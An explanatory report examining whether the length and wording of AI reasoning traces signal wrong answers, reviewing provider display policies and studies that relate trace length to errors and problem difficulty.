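# Visible reasoning traces as warnings of wrong AI answers

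## What do users see of a model's reasoning, and what would make it a useful warning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long working text before it answers. Language models produce text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so a model that writes its working first can build its answer on that working. Developers usually train models to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as a correct answer. The working text is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought.

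Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes three lines of arithmetic before answering 21: 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147, 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21. Each line supplies a number needed in the next step. Harder problems take much more writing, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic says the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail.

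According to DeepSeek's guide *Thinking Mode*, the purpose of the trace is to improve the answer's accuracy. A user who can see the abandoned approaches and failed checks may also hope to learn from them when to distrust the answer.

### What the products display

Providers differ widely in how much of the reasoning trace they reveal. Their documentation from June to November 2026 is written for developers, who decide what their own users see.

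DeepSeek returns the whole trace in a field next to the answer, and its models write one unless the developer switches the feature off. In its 2025 documentation, DeepSeek said it gave access to the trace so users could "view, display, and distill" it. Distilling means training another model on the output.

The raw trace is also available from gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing users a summary of the trace instead, with a second model screening the summary for harmful material.

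OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning trace for models it hosts itself. Developers get a summary only if they request one, and in some cases they must first verify their organisation. Google has the same arrangement for its Gemini models, and its *Gemini thinking* adds that the summary may be empty if the model did little reasoning. At Anthropic, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model from the one that answers writes the summary, and on the newest models the summary field is empty by default. Some of those models may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer. A program that calls a current model from any of these three companies with default settings therefore gets the answer with no reasoning text.

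Chat applications sit in between. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, note that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down. Until users open it, they learn only that the model is working and how long it takes, either from a timer or from waiting.

The companies' reasons for withholding the trace have little to do with errors. Anthropic says it does so to prevent misuse, and that it leaves the field empty so that the visible answer starts sooner. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Willison took competitive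 advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want other firms to train their models on its traces, a use that DeepSeek invited.

Google comes closest to treating the reasoning as a guide to mistakes, advising developers to study the reasoning summary when a response is not what they expected. This can help them diagnose an answer they already suspect, but a warning has to reach users who do not suspect the answer.

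Competition has led companies to show both more and less of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with its reasoning visible, and eWeek reported that OpenAI then revised the reasoning display of its o3-mini model to make it easier to follow. Anthropic instead began showing less. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

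Providers' choices about which reasoning to show also limit research. Fernandes and colleagues wanted to compare full traces with summaries, but GPT-5 supplies only summaries, so they took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b. The two conditions therefore differed in model as well as display. To reduce the effect of using different models, they chose problems on which the two did equally well.

### Which cues survive the display

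A cue is any feature of the visible reasoning that a user could take as a sign of error. The most obvious cue is length, which a raw trace shows directly but a summary does not. Developers who see only a summary can usually still find the length, because OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens with each response. OpenAI's sample response, for example, lists 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens. Someone using a chat application can only judge length by the waiting time.

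A trace's length also depends on settings unrelated to the answer's quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users choose how much the model thinks, from "Instant" to "Extra High" and, on some plans, "Pro". A trace may be long because the question was hard for the model, or because the user had left the slider on a high setting.

Hedge markers, which are words of doubt such as "might", "I'm not sure" or "wait", appear in a raw trace wherever the model wrote them, but in a summary only if the summarising model keeps them. Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but that promise does not cover tone. A summary can also omit the step that contains the mistake, in which case the reader cannot check it.

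### Two links between a trace and a warning

A visible cue works as a warning only if it is associated with wrong answers and makes users more doubtful. The strength of that association is called cue validity, and the cue's effect on what people believe or decide is called cue use.

An invented example shows why neither is enough alone. A model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Twelve of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones have long traces. Length is then a fairly valid cue, since 12 of the 28 answers with long traces are wrong (43%), compared with 8 of the other 72 (11%). Three users each have time to check 28 answers.

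- One takes a long trace as a sign of trouble, checks the 28 long ones and finds 12 errors.
- Another pays no attention to length, checks 28 at random and can expect to find between 5 and 6.
- The last takes a long trace for careful work, so she accepts those answers and spends her checks on the short ones. She can expect to find about 3.

All three users see the same traces. The last user would have done better without seeing any reasoning, because she interprets a valid cue backwards. If long traces were equally common among right and wrong answers, all three would find between 5 and 6 errors on average, however much attention they paid. A trace is a useful warning only when some feature of it is related to errors and the reader interprets that feature correctly.

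Researchers need a measure of the first link that does not depend on where a user draws the line between "long" and "short". They usually use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the score is the shortness of the trace. The right answer has a short trace and the wrong answer a long one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both traces are long or both are short with probability 0.44, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

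### Reading the surface or checking the steps

Length and hedge markers are surface cues that a user can notice in seconds without knowing the subject, which makes them attractive for the questions people most need help with. But their connection with error is only statistical.

A user can also check each step of the trace for errors. If the second line of Anthropic's example had given the remainder as 31, a user could find the mistake by multiplying 3 by 147. This kind of checking doesn't depend on a statistical link between style and error, but it takes time and competence, and the trace must still include the steps. It also covers only what the model wrote, which may not be what led to the answer.

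In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measure separately whether people can detect and locate an error planted in the reasoning, and whether their trust matches the evidence in front of them. They also distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it, since the same reasoning can appear as one continuous chain, a plan with its execution, or a list of subproblems.

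In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to make it impossible for participants to check answers independently. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but, in most cases, too little to solve the problem. This is a hard but realistic test for a trace, because people who can verify an answer themselves have less need of a warning.

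### Measuring what people do with a display

To test whether a display of reasoning helps, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and ask which are right. A comparison group, the answer-only baseline, sees the answers without any reasoning. Researchers measure the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of right answers that people judge to be right, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right.

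Both are necessary, because a display can raise the first just by making people more willing to accept any answer. In another invented example with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people accept 50 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones on the baseline. Displays A and B both raise acceptance of right answers to 70.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements out of 200 | Sensitivity (d-prime) |
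|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50 | 30 | 120 | 0.52 |
| Display A | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.52 |
| Display B | 70 | 30 | 140 | 1.05 |

Both displays lead people to accept 20 more right answers. Display A also leads them to accept 20 more wrong ones, so they make the same number of correct judgements as before. Display B doesn't change how many wrong answers they accept, so they make 20 more correct judgements. A study that reported only the acceptance of right answers would not show this difference.

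The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate). The z function converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52. D-prime is therefore 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 for display A and 0.52 − (−0.52) for display B, which comes to 1.05 when calculated from unrounded values.

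Acceptance bias is the tendency to say that an answer is right. One common index is c, minus half the sum of the same two z-values, so a positive c means reluctance to accept answers. Here c goes from 0.26 on the baseline to −0.26 with display A, so people who see A are as biased toward accepting answers as they were toward rejecting them before.

Conversely, a display full of hesitation might lead people to accept only 15 of the 100 wrong answers, but also only 30 of the 100 right ones. Sensitivity would still be about 0.5, because the display would only have made people more suspicious of every answer. Display B is not a warning in the strict sense either, since people catch no more wrong answers than before. A true warning lowers the false acceptance rate without an equivalent loss among the right answers.

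Published studies do not all use these measures, and similar names can refer to different quantities. Palod and colleagues use "recall" for the correct acceptance rate. Their "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which differs from the false acceptance rate. In the invented example, false trust is 38% for the baseline, 42% with display A and 30% with display B.

False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right nine times in ten, people who saw display A and behaved as before would have a false trust of about 7%. Palod and colleagues fixed the share of right answers at half because users who accept everything from a nearly perfect model are seldom wrong, which makes every display look good. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors, partly because they measured different things.

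## Do wrong answers come with longer reasoning?

In mathematics, wrong answers have longer reasoning traces on average than right ones. Researchers have found this in many small open models, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what they compare. Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so part of the difference would appear even if, on any given problem, the length of a trace were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

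### Right and wrong answers across six benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran about 30 open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on six mathematics benchmarks, several times each. They counted the right and wrong responses at each length. Short responses were mostly right, and errors became more common as responses got longer, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. In nearly all the models, wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones.

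Responses close to the limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, because the model ran out of tokens before it finished. But among complete responses well below the limit, longer ones were also wrong more often. This pattern was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend length as a practical way to identify failed responses. However, their histograms pool six benchmarks of very different difficulty and don't give the average difference in length between right and wrong answers. One of their models, a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek's R1, solved 94% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark but 52% of those from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. If the AIME problems also draw longer responses, long responses would tend to be wrong more often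 because more of them are attempts at harder problems.

### How difficulty widens the gap

An across-problem comparison looks at right and wrong answers to different problems. A within-problem comparison looks at one model's right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed. An invented example shows how far their results can differ. A model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one.

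| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Average tokens when right | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| Average tokens when wrong | 3,000 | 10,000 | 9,125 |
| Gap | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,625 |

The pooled gap of about 5,600 tokens is nearly three times the larger of the two gaps within a problem because 90 of the 120 right attempts are at the easy problem, where traces are short, and 70 of the 80 wrong attempts are at the hard one, where traces are long. The average for wrong attempts is (10 × 3,000 + 70 × 10,000) / 80 = 9,125 tokens.

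Most of the pooled gap would remain if right and wrong attempts at the same problem were equally long. If every attempt took 2,000 tokens at the easy problem and 8,000 at the hard one, wrong attempts would still average 3,750 tokens more than right ones. The pooled gap can even be the reverse of the gap within each problem. If wrong attempts were 1,000 tokens shorter than right ones at both problems, they would still average 2,750 tokens more in the pool.

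In real data, too, trace length varied more with puzzle difficulty than with whether the answer was wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation* (Wang, 2026) analysed traces from six open reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Wang estimates that traces would be about 3.4 times as long on a puzzle that no model solved as on one that every model solved. On the same puzzle, wrong traces were only a quarter to a third longer than right ones. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the same-puzzle figure compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model.

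If long traces go with errors because hard questions lead to both, a long trace still indicates that the model is more likely to be wrong. That may be enough for a user who only wants a warning, but the user may already know that the question is hard, and difficulty can't separate a right attempt at a hard question from a wrong one. Only a difference in length between right and wrong attempts at the same problem shows that length is related to how the attempt went.

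### Repeated attempts at the same problem

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) measured the difference in length between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They used two small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. Each model made ten attempts at each of 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics benchmarks. Yi and colleagues dropped the problems that a model always solved or always failed, since these allow no comparison. For each remaining problem, they took the difference between the average lengths of the right and wrong attempts.

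Wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer for the smaller model and 5,910 tokens longer for the larger one. These gaps are large compared with the larger model's average output in the main evaluation, which was 5,034 tokens on Minerva, one of the five benchmarks, and 11,382 on AIME.

Yi and colleagues do not report how many of the 150 problems remained, or whether they dropped attempts that hit the token limit. Such attempts count as wrong and have the greatest possible length, so a few of them could produce much of the gap.

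Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, compared only attempts that reached an answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Ranking attempts at the same problem from shortest to longest gave an average AUROC of 0.715 on MATH500 and 0.636 on GSM8K.

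The difference in length between right and wrong attempts at the same problem therefore does not depend on cut-off attempts, but it is modest. When a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem are paired at random, the wrong one is shorter in more than a quarter of pairs on MATH500 and more than a third on GSM8K. It is harder to say how much a user can infer from a single trace, or whether the relationship holds in new subjects.

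The within-problem comparison was also possible for only 31 of the 200 MATH500 problems and 96 of the 300 GSM8K problems, because the model's answers to the others were all correct or all wrong. On 15 of the MATH500 problems, all 16 attempts failed. The comparison cannot show whether reasoning length would warn of errors on problems the model gets wrong every time.

### What the model's own confidence adds

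A model's internal probabilities might be a better warning of a wrong answer than the length of its reasoning. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability and low when several share it. Products rarely show token confidence to users, but developers could use it to flag doubtful answers.

Mallappa audited DeepConf, a method that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its lowest average. Developers can use the score to discard doubtful attempts before a majority vote among the rest. Among attempts at the same problem, the score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500, well below the AUROC for reasoning length, and 0.625 on GSM8K, about the same as for length.

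Mallappa then removed the effect of length from the score by subtracting, within each problem, the problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, fitting a line that predicts the score from the log length, and ranking attempts by the part of the score the line did not predict. The AUROC fell to 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, neither distinguishable from chance, so on these problems the score was mostly an indirect measure of length.

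Taking the lowest average causes this, because a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. Similarly, the coldest day of a year is at least as cold as the coldest day of any month in it. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would smooth out the low points if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly, so the averages still vary.

Mallappa checked this within individual attempts, so that differences between attempts could not affect the result. As the examined portion of a MATH500 attempt grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest average confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the confidence values, which keeps the values but removes the drift, the fall shrank to 0.15.

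After the correction for length, wrong attempts still had more rapid token-to-token fluctuation in confidence, but this signal was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Combining it with length did no better than length alone. These results cover one small model, and the DeepConf paper reports gains for much larger models on harder problems, where length and correctness may be related differently.

### Why wrong attempts run longer

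Difficulty accounts for much of the difference in reasoning length between problems. The larger model that Yi and colleagues tested averaged 11,382 tokens on AIME, where it solved 37% of problems, and 3,442 on an easier benchmark called MathQA, where it solved 83%. Length also depends on the type of question. The model solved 66.3% of both the AMC competition problems and the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but averaged 7,414 tokens on the first and 1,528 on the second.

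Difficulty cannot explain why wrong attempts run longer than correct ones at the same problem. One proposed explanation is that a failing search does not stop. Yi and colleagues print part of a trace for a problem about two dog walkers. Denali has 16 dogs and Nate has 12, and the ratio of their pay is the same whether Denali gains 4x dogs or x of Nate's dogs move to Denali. The equation (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x) has the solutions 0 and 5. The problem rules out 0, so the answer is 5.

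The model kept getting x = 0, rejected it as not allowed, and started again with a new reading of the question. It considered whether the ratio referred to total dogs, pay per dog or averages. Each failed check added text without getting closer to the answer. An attempt that set up the equation correctly could have ended within a few lines.

Wang offers a more general explanation. People stop working on a problem when more thought no longer seems worth the effort, but a model may have learned to treat further reasoning as worthwhile long after it stops improving the chance of success. Training could produce this habit if it rewards features of long responses as well as correct answers. Wang has not tested this explanation, but proposes giving repeated runs of the same model random token budgets and measuring whether accuracy keeps rising as the budget increases.

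Models may write more when they are wrong even without training in long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate trace before answering, also wrote longer outputs when it was wrong on one of Wang's tasks.

Some evidence suggests that much of the length does not improve the answer. Yi and colleagues retrained the two models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for straying from the length of the shortest correct attempt in each group. The larger model's outputs became about 62% shorter. Its accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks and fell by about half a point on other benchmarks. If long reasoning were a major cause of errors, such a large cut should have raised accuracy outside mathematics too. Extra length therefore seems more likely to be mostly a symptom of difficulty with the problem, or padding.

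Traces that reach right answers also contain padding. Yi and colleagues used another model to find the point in each trace where the right answer first appeared. After retraining, the share of the trace after that point fell by 15 to 20 percentage points. When a model keeps checking an answer it already has, its right attempts become closer in length to its wrong ones, so length is a weaker sign of error.

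Some traces grow long because the model starts repeating itself. Yi and colleagues show a trace from the smaller model, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, that collapses into repetitions of "Wait" and stray words. Wang found a milder form on Cortes, a set of two-way judgements about how things are related. The repetition rate for five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in right traces of comparable length.

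Loops also depend on how the operator runs the model. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that extremely long traces were more common when models always chose the most probable next token than when they sampled at random from the likely candidates.

Token limits alone can make wrong attempts longer on average than correct ones. In Mallappa's experiment, 21.4% of MATH500 attempts were wrong and 17.7% hit the limit, so up to 83% of the failures may have run out of tokens. On GSM8K the share is at most 29%. Users don't need a subtle warning of these failures, since they receive no answer.

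Some long attempts reach the right answer. When Mallappa simulated a fixed token cap on every attempt before a majority vote, accuracy fell far below that of making fewer attempts, because the cap removed correct long attempts.

### Trace length and human response time

If difficulty lengthens traces, problems that take people longer should also have longer traces. Across the 400 H-ARC puzzles, Wang found a weak positive rank correlation between trace length and human response time for five reasoning models, ranging from 0.16 to 0.30. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models and people ordered the puzzles identically, and 0 would mean no relationship. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation was −0.05.

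Arthur found a somewhat stronger relationship on a task with less formal structure, choosing the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. In one item, the observations are that Alec works at a Renaissance fair and that people have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur divided 120 participants into four groups and gave each group 40 different items, so about 30 people answered each item. Seven reasoning models answered all 160.

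Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of item length before correlating trace length with people's response times. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The length of gpt-oss-120b's traces therefore accounts for 30% of the variation in response times that remains after removing the effect of item length. Some of the other 70% is noise in the human times, which no model could predict.

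Chat users normally see only one run, and the length of a single trace is a noisy measure of an item's difficulty. When Arthur averaged trace lengths over 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b with random sampling, the correlation between length and difficulty rose from 0.41 to 0.55. With Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.32.

Arthur's results also show that models tend to be wrong where people disagree. On items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, 82.5% of human answers were correct. On items it got wrong, 47.8% were, so people were almost evenly split between the two options. Across items, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. These figures don't measure the length of reasoning traces, but they suggest that a user's own judgement is least reliable on the questions where a warning would help most.

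### People spend longer on the attempts they solve

People and models may take longer on the same problems but use the extra time differently. Wang compared right and wrong attempts at the same item in three collections of human and model data. The third, INTUIT, tests everyday physical and social inferences from short stories. The table converts Wang's log-scale estimates into percentages.

| Task | People's time on right attempts, compared with wrong ones | Models' trace length on right attempts, compared with wrong ones |
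|---|---|---|
| H-ARC (grid puzzles) | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT (everyday inferences) | 11% longer, within the range of chance | 28% shorter |
| Cortes (relations) | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On H-ARC and Cortes, people spent clearly longer on the attempts they solved. But on H-ARC and INTUIT, the models' traces were longer when they failed. Failed H-ARC traces also contained more hedge markers than correct ones of similar length.

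On Cortes, whether wrong or right traces were longer depended on the comparison. Wrong traces were longer for every model when items were pooled. When Wang compared models on the same item, right traces were longer. When Wang estimated each item's difficulty from human and model data together, wrong traces were longer again. Each model made only five to eight errors on the task, so there is little basis for choosing between these results.

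Records of people's actions on H-ARC suggest why their successful attempts take longer than their failed ones. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people gave up or guessed early, while others worked hard and still failed. After Wang accounted for the number of edits, the time difference between right and wrong attempts shrank by about half, so part of the extra time was extra work on the puzzle.

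The data do not identify individual participants, so it is hard to tell whether the same person would do better by spending longer. More careful people may both spend longer and solve more. The AI attempts also come from different models, so differences in ability and style could affect those results too.

Across puzzles, people follow a pattern closer to the models'. Wang estimates that people would take about 1.7 times as long on a puzzle that nobody solved as on one that everybody solved. When all attempts are pooled, this nearly cancels people's tendency to spend less time on failed attempts at the same puzzle. Overall, people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter than their successful ones, while the models' failed traces were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones.

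People's own experience of solving problems may therefore mislead them about a model's trace. Among people working on the same puzzle, those who work longer tend to succeed more often. A user who expects the same of a reasoning model would take a long trace as a sign of careful work, but on the mathematics problems and grid puzzles in these studies it was more often a sign of failure.

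## Can a user tell from the length of one trace that its answer is wrong?

The length of a single trace changes the odds that its answer is wrong, but it is seldom enough to tell whether the answer is wrong. When a model is usually right, most of its long traces also end in right answers. The user must also decide what counts as long. Researchers can compare each trace with hundreds of others from the same model on the same kind of question, but a user with only one trace and no record of the model's usual length has to guess.

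### Distrusting the longest traces

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its 20 longest traces include 6 of its 10 errors, but the other 14 end in correct answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 20 traces | 14 | 6 | 30% |
| Other 80 traces | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| All 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

A user who has time to check 20 answers finds 6 errors by checking those with the longest traces, compared with an expected 2 by checking at random. But even these answers are more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, so a user who rejects all 20 without checking them loses 14 right answers and still accepts 4 errors.

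The chance that an answer with a long trace is wrong also depends on how often the model errs. The rule in the example flags 60% of wrong answers and about 16% of right ones. At the same rates, 79% of flagged answers would be wrong if the model were right half the time, but fewer than 4% would be wrong if it were right 99% of the time.

Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested a similar rule on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model. Singal asked the model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. It gave no clear answer to 22% of them and was right on 91.1% of the rest. Discarding the 20% of those answers with the longest traces raised accuracy to 93.8%.

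These percentages imply that the rule discarded about 152 answers, including 30 of the 69 wrong ones. The other 122, or four in five, were right.

Singal ran the same test on HallusionBench, a harder set of questions about illusions, edited images and charts. Discarding answers by the rule raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.2%. About 36% of the discarded answers were wrong this time, because the model made more errors overall, but the rule discarded less than a third of all the wrong answers.

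### How well length ranks answers

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested trace length on eight open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model made eight attempts at 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, producing 74,944 answers in total. MATH-500, AIME and AMC have open-ended mathematics problems with numerical answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has questions on a range of academic subjects with ten options each.

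The AUROC for trace length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on the three mathematics benchmarks, but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. At the top of the mathematics range, a random wrong answer has a longer trace than a random right one in about 96 of 100 pairs. At the bottom of the multiple-choice range, this is true in only about 52 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

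Althoubi marked answers by exact match, so a grader's bias against long answers could not have caused the mathematics results. The multiple-choice results have a small flaw because the grader counted as wrong any response it could not match to an option. For Google's Gemma models, those responses tended to be longer, which inflates the Gemma figures.

These scores all compare traces from different problems, so they partly reflect how hard each problem is. On MATH-500, scores for Althoubi's eight models ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, while Mallappa's comparison of attempts at the same problem gave 0.715 for a different, smaller model. The part due to difficulty is useful to someone who has no idea how hard a question is, but less useful to an expert who can already judge that.

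Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can warn of wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Nothing in the output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even a signal that identified every guess could do no better than chance at telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC could not exceed K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

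Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its valid GPQA-Diamond answers right. Since c is 25% on that benchmark, K is 18%, more than half of the model's right answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. But the four reasoning models have ceilings between 0.86 and 0.93 on the same benchmark, well above the best result for length on any multiple-choice set, so guessing explains only part of why length is a weak signal.

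In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models, including Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered academic subjects, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level expertise and trivia. The median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one, but the two distributions of lengths overlapped heavily.

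Trace length alone predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.686, so in nearly a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the longer trace. Averaged over the possible length cut-offs, about 42% of answers with traces longer than the cut-off were wrong, compared with about 25% of all answers. Braun and colleagues excluded responses that ran out of tokens, so truncated responses did not cause this gap.

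They also sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and measured length's AUROC within each, which fell to 0.524. Length should predict errors less well when the lengths are nearly equal, so the fall does not make the cue worthless. But a user looking at a trace of middling length learns almost nothing from small differences in length.

### The dispute over reasoning training

Researchers disagree about whether trace length is a sign of a wrong answer only in reasoning models. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argued in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the signal appears only after reasoning training.

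They compared Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, with six reasoning models built from it, using ten datasets that covered medicine, science, trivia and other subjects. Althoubi summarises their results as an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60 for the ordinary models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models. In the reasoning models, length did about as well on average as asking the model to state its confidence.

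Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500. The four models running with reasoning averaged 0.872 and the four running without it averaged 0.878. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest at 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

Althoubi attributes the conflicting results to answer format, arguing that response length varies little on the question sets Devic and colleagues used but rises with difficulty over a wide range in open-ended mathematics. In that setting, length can be a strong signal with or without reasoning training.

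The Gemma results are good evidence that reasoning training is unnecessary in mathematics. However, the two Gemma models are the only clean test of this, because the other two conditions without reasoning used Qwen3 models that had already been through reasoning training and just had their thinking mode switched off.

Answer format is a less certain explanation. Althoubi's open-ended questions are all mathematics and none of the multiple-choice benchmarks is purely mathematical, so the format might matter less than the subject. Devic and colleagues found that, for the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, length had nearly the same AUROC on TriviaQA (0.81), where the model writes its own answer, as on MedQA (0.795), a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

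Devic and colleagues compared related models and found that reasoning training makes length a stronger sign of error on knowledge questions, and neither side's data rule this out. In mathematics, a user can reasonably treat unusually long working as a warning whether or not the product is a reasoning model. On other subjects, the evidence that length signals error comes mainly from reasoning models.

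Devic and colleagues also checked whether length was only a stand-in for difficulty. In a set of 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, length still predicted wrong answers better than chance within each level. But it tended to be less informative on harder groups of questions where the model was often wrong.

### No fixed cut-off for a long trace

A user can't apply any of these AUROCs without knowing how long the model's traces usually are. The usual length varies by subject, as Althoubi's figures for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode show.

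| Benchmark | Average output in tokens | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 3,186 | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4,376 | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 7,219 | 69% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 7,888 | 93% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 14,535 | 76% |

An output of 7,500 tokens is about average for this model on both AMC and GPQA-Diamond, but the model is wrong more than four times as often on GPQA-Diamond (31% of attempts) as on AMC (7%).

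Average trace length also varies by subject. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), two reasoning models generally wrote shorter traces on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, than on AIME mathematics problems or graduate-level questions. So a trace that is long for a legal question might be short for a mathematics question.

Trace length also varies between models on the same questions. Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 15,083 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. A user who learned from one model what counts as a long trace would misjudge most traces from the other.

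Althoubi compared the AUROC of trace length on MATH-500 with its AUROC on the four other benchmarks. It was lower on the other benchmarks for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Gemma-3-27B, which had the strongest signal on MATH-500, fell the most, from 0.929 to about 0.71. Two of the four other benchmarks are multiple choice, so some of this loss reflects the type of question and not just its unfamiliarity. A user who trusts the cue on one kind of problem can expect it to work less well on another.

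Applying a cut-off from one dataset to another is even harder. Singal took the length that separated the longest fifth of answers about objects in photographs and used it as the cut-off on HallusionBench. This left the model with answers to only 23.2% of the questions, compared with 69.9% when Singal set the cut-off on HallusionBench itself.

It is hard to judge an answer from the length of one trace because average lengths differ between sets of questions. When the model said yes to a question about a photograph, its traces averaged 60 tokens if the answer was right and 74 if it was wrong. On HallusionBench, the averages were 176 and 323. The average trace for a right answer on HallusionBench was therefore more than twice as long as the average trace for a wrong "yes" about a photograph.

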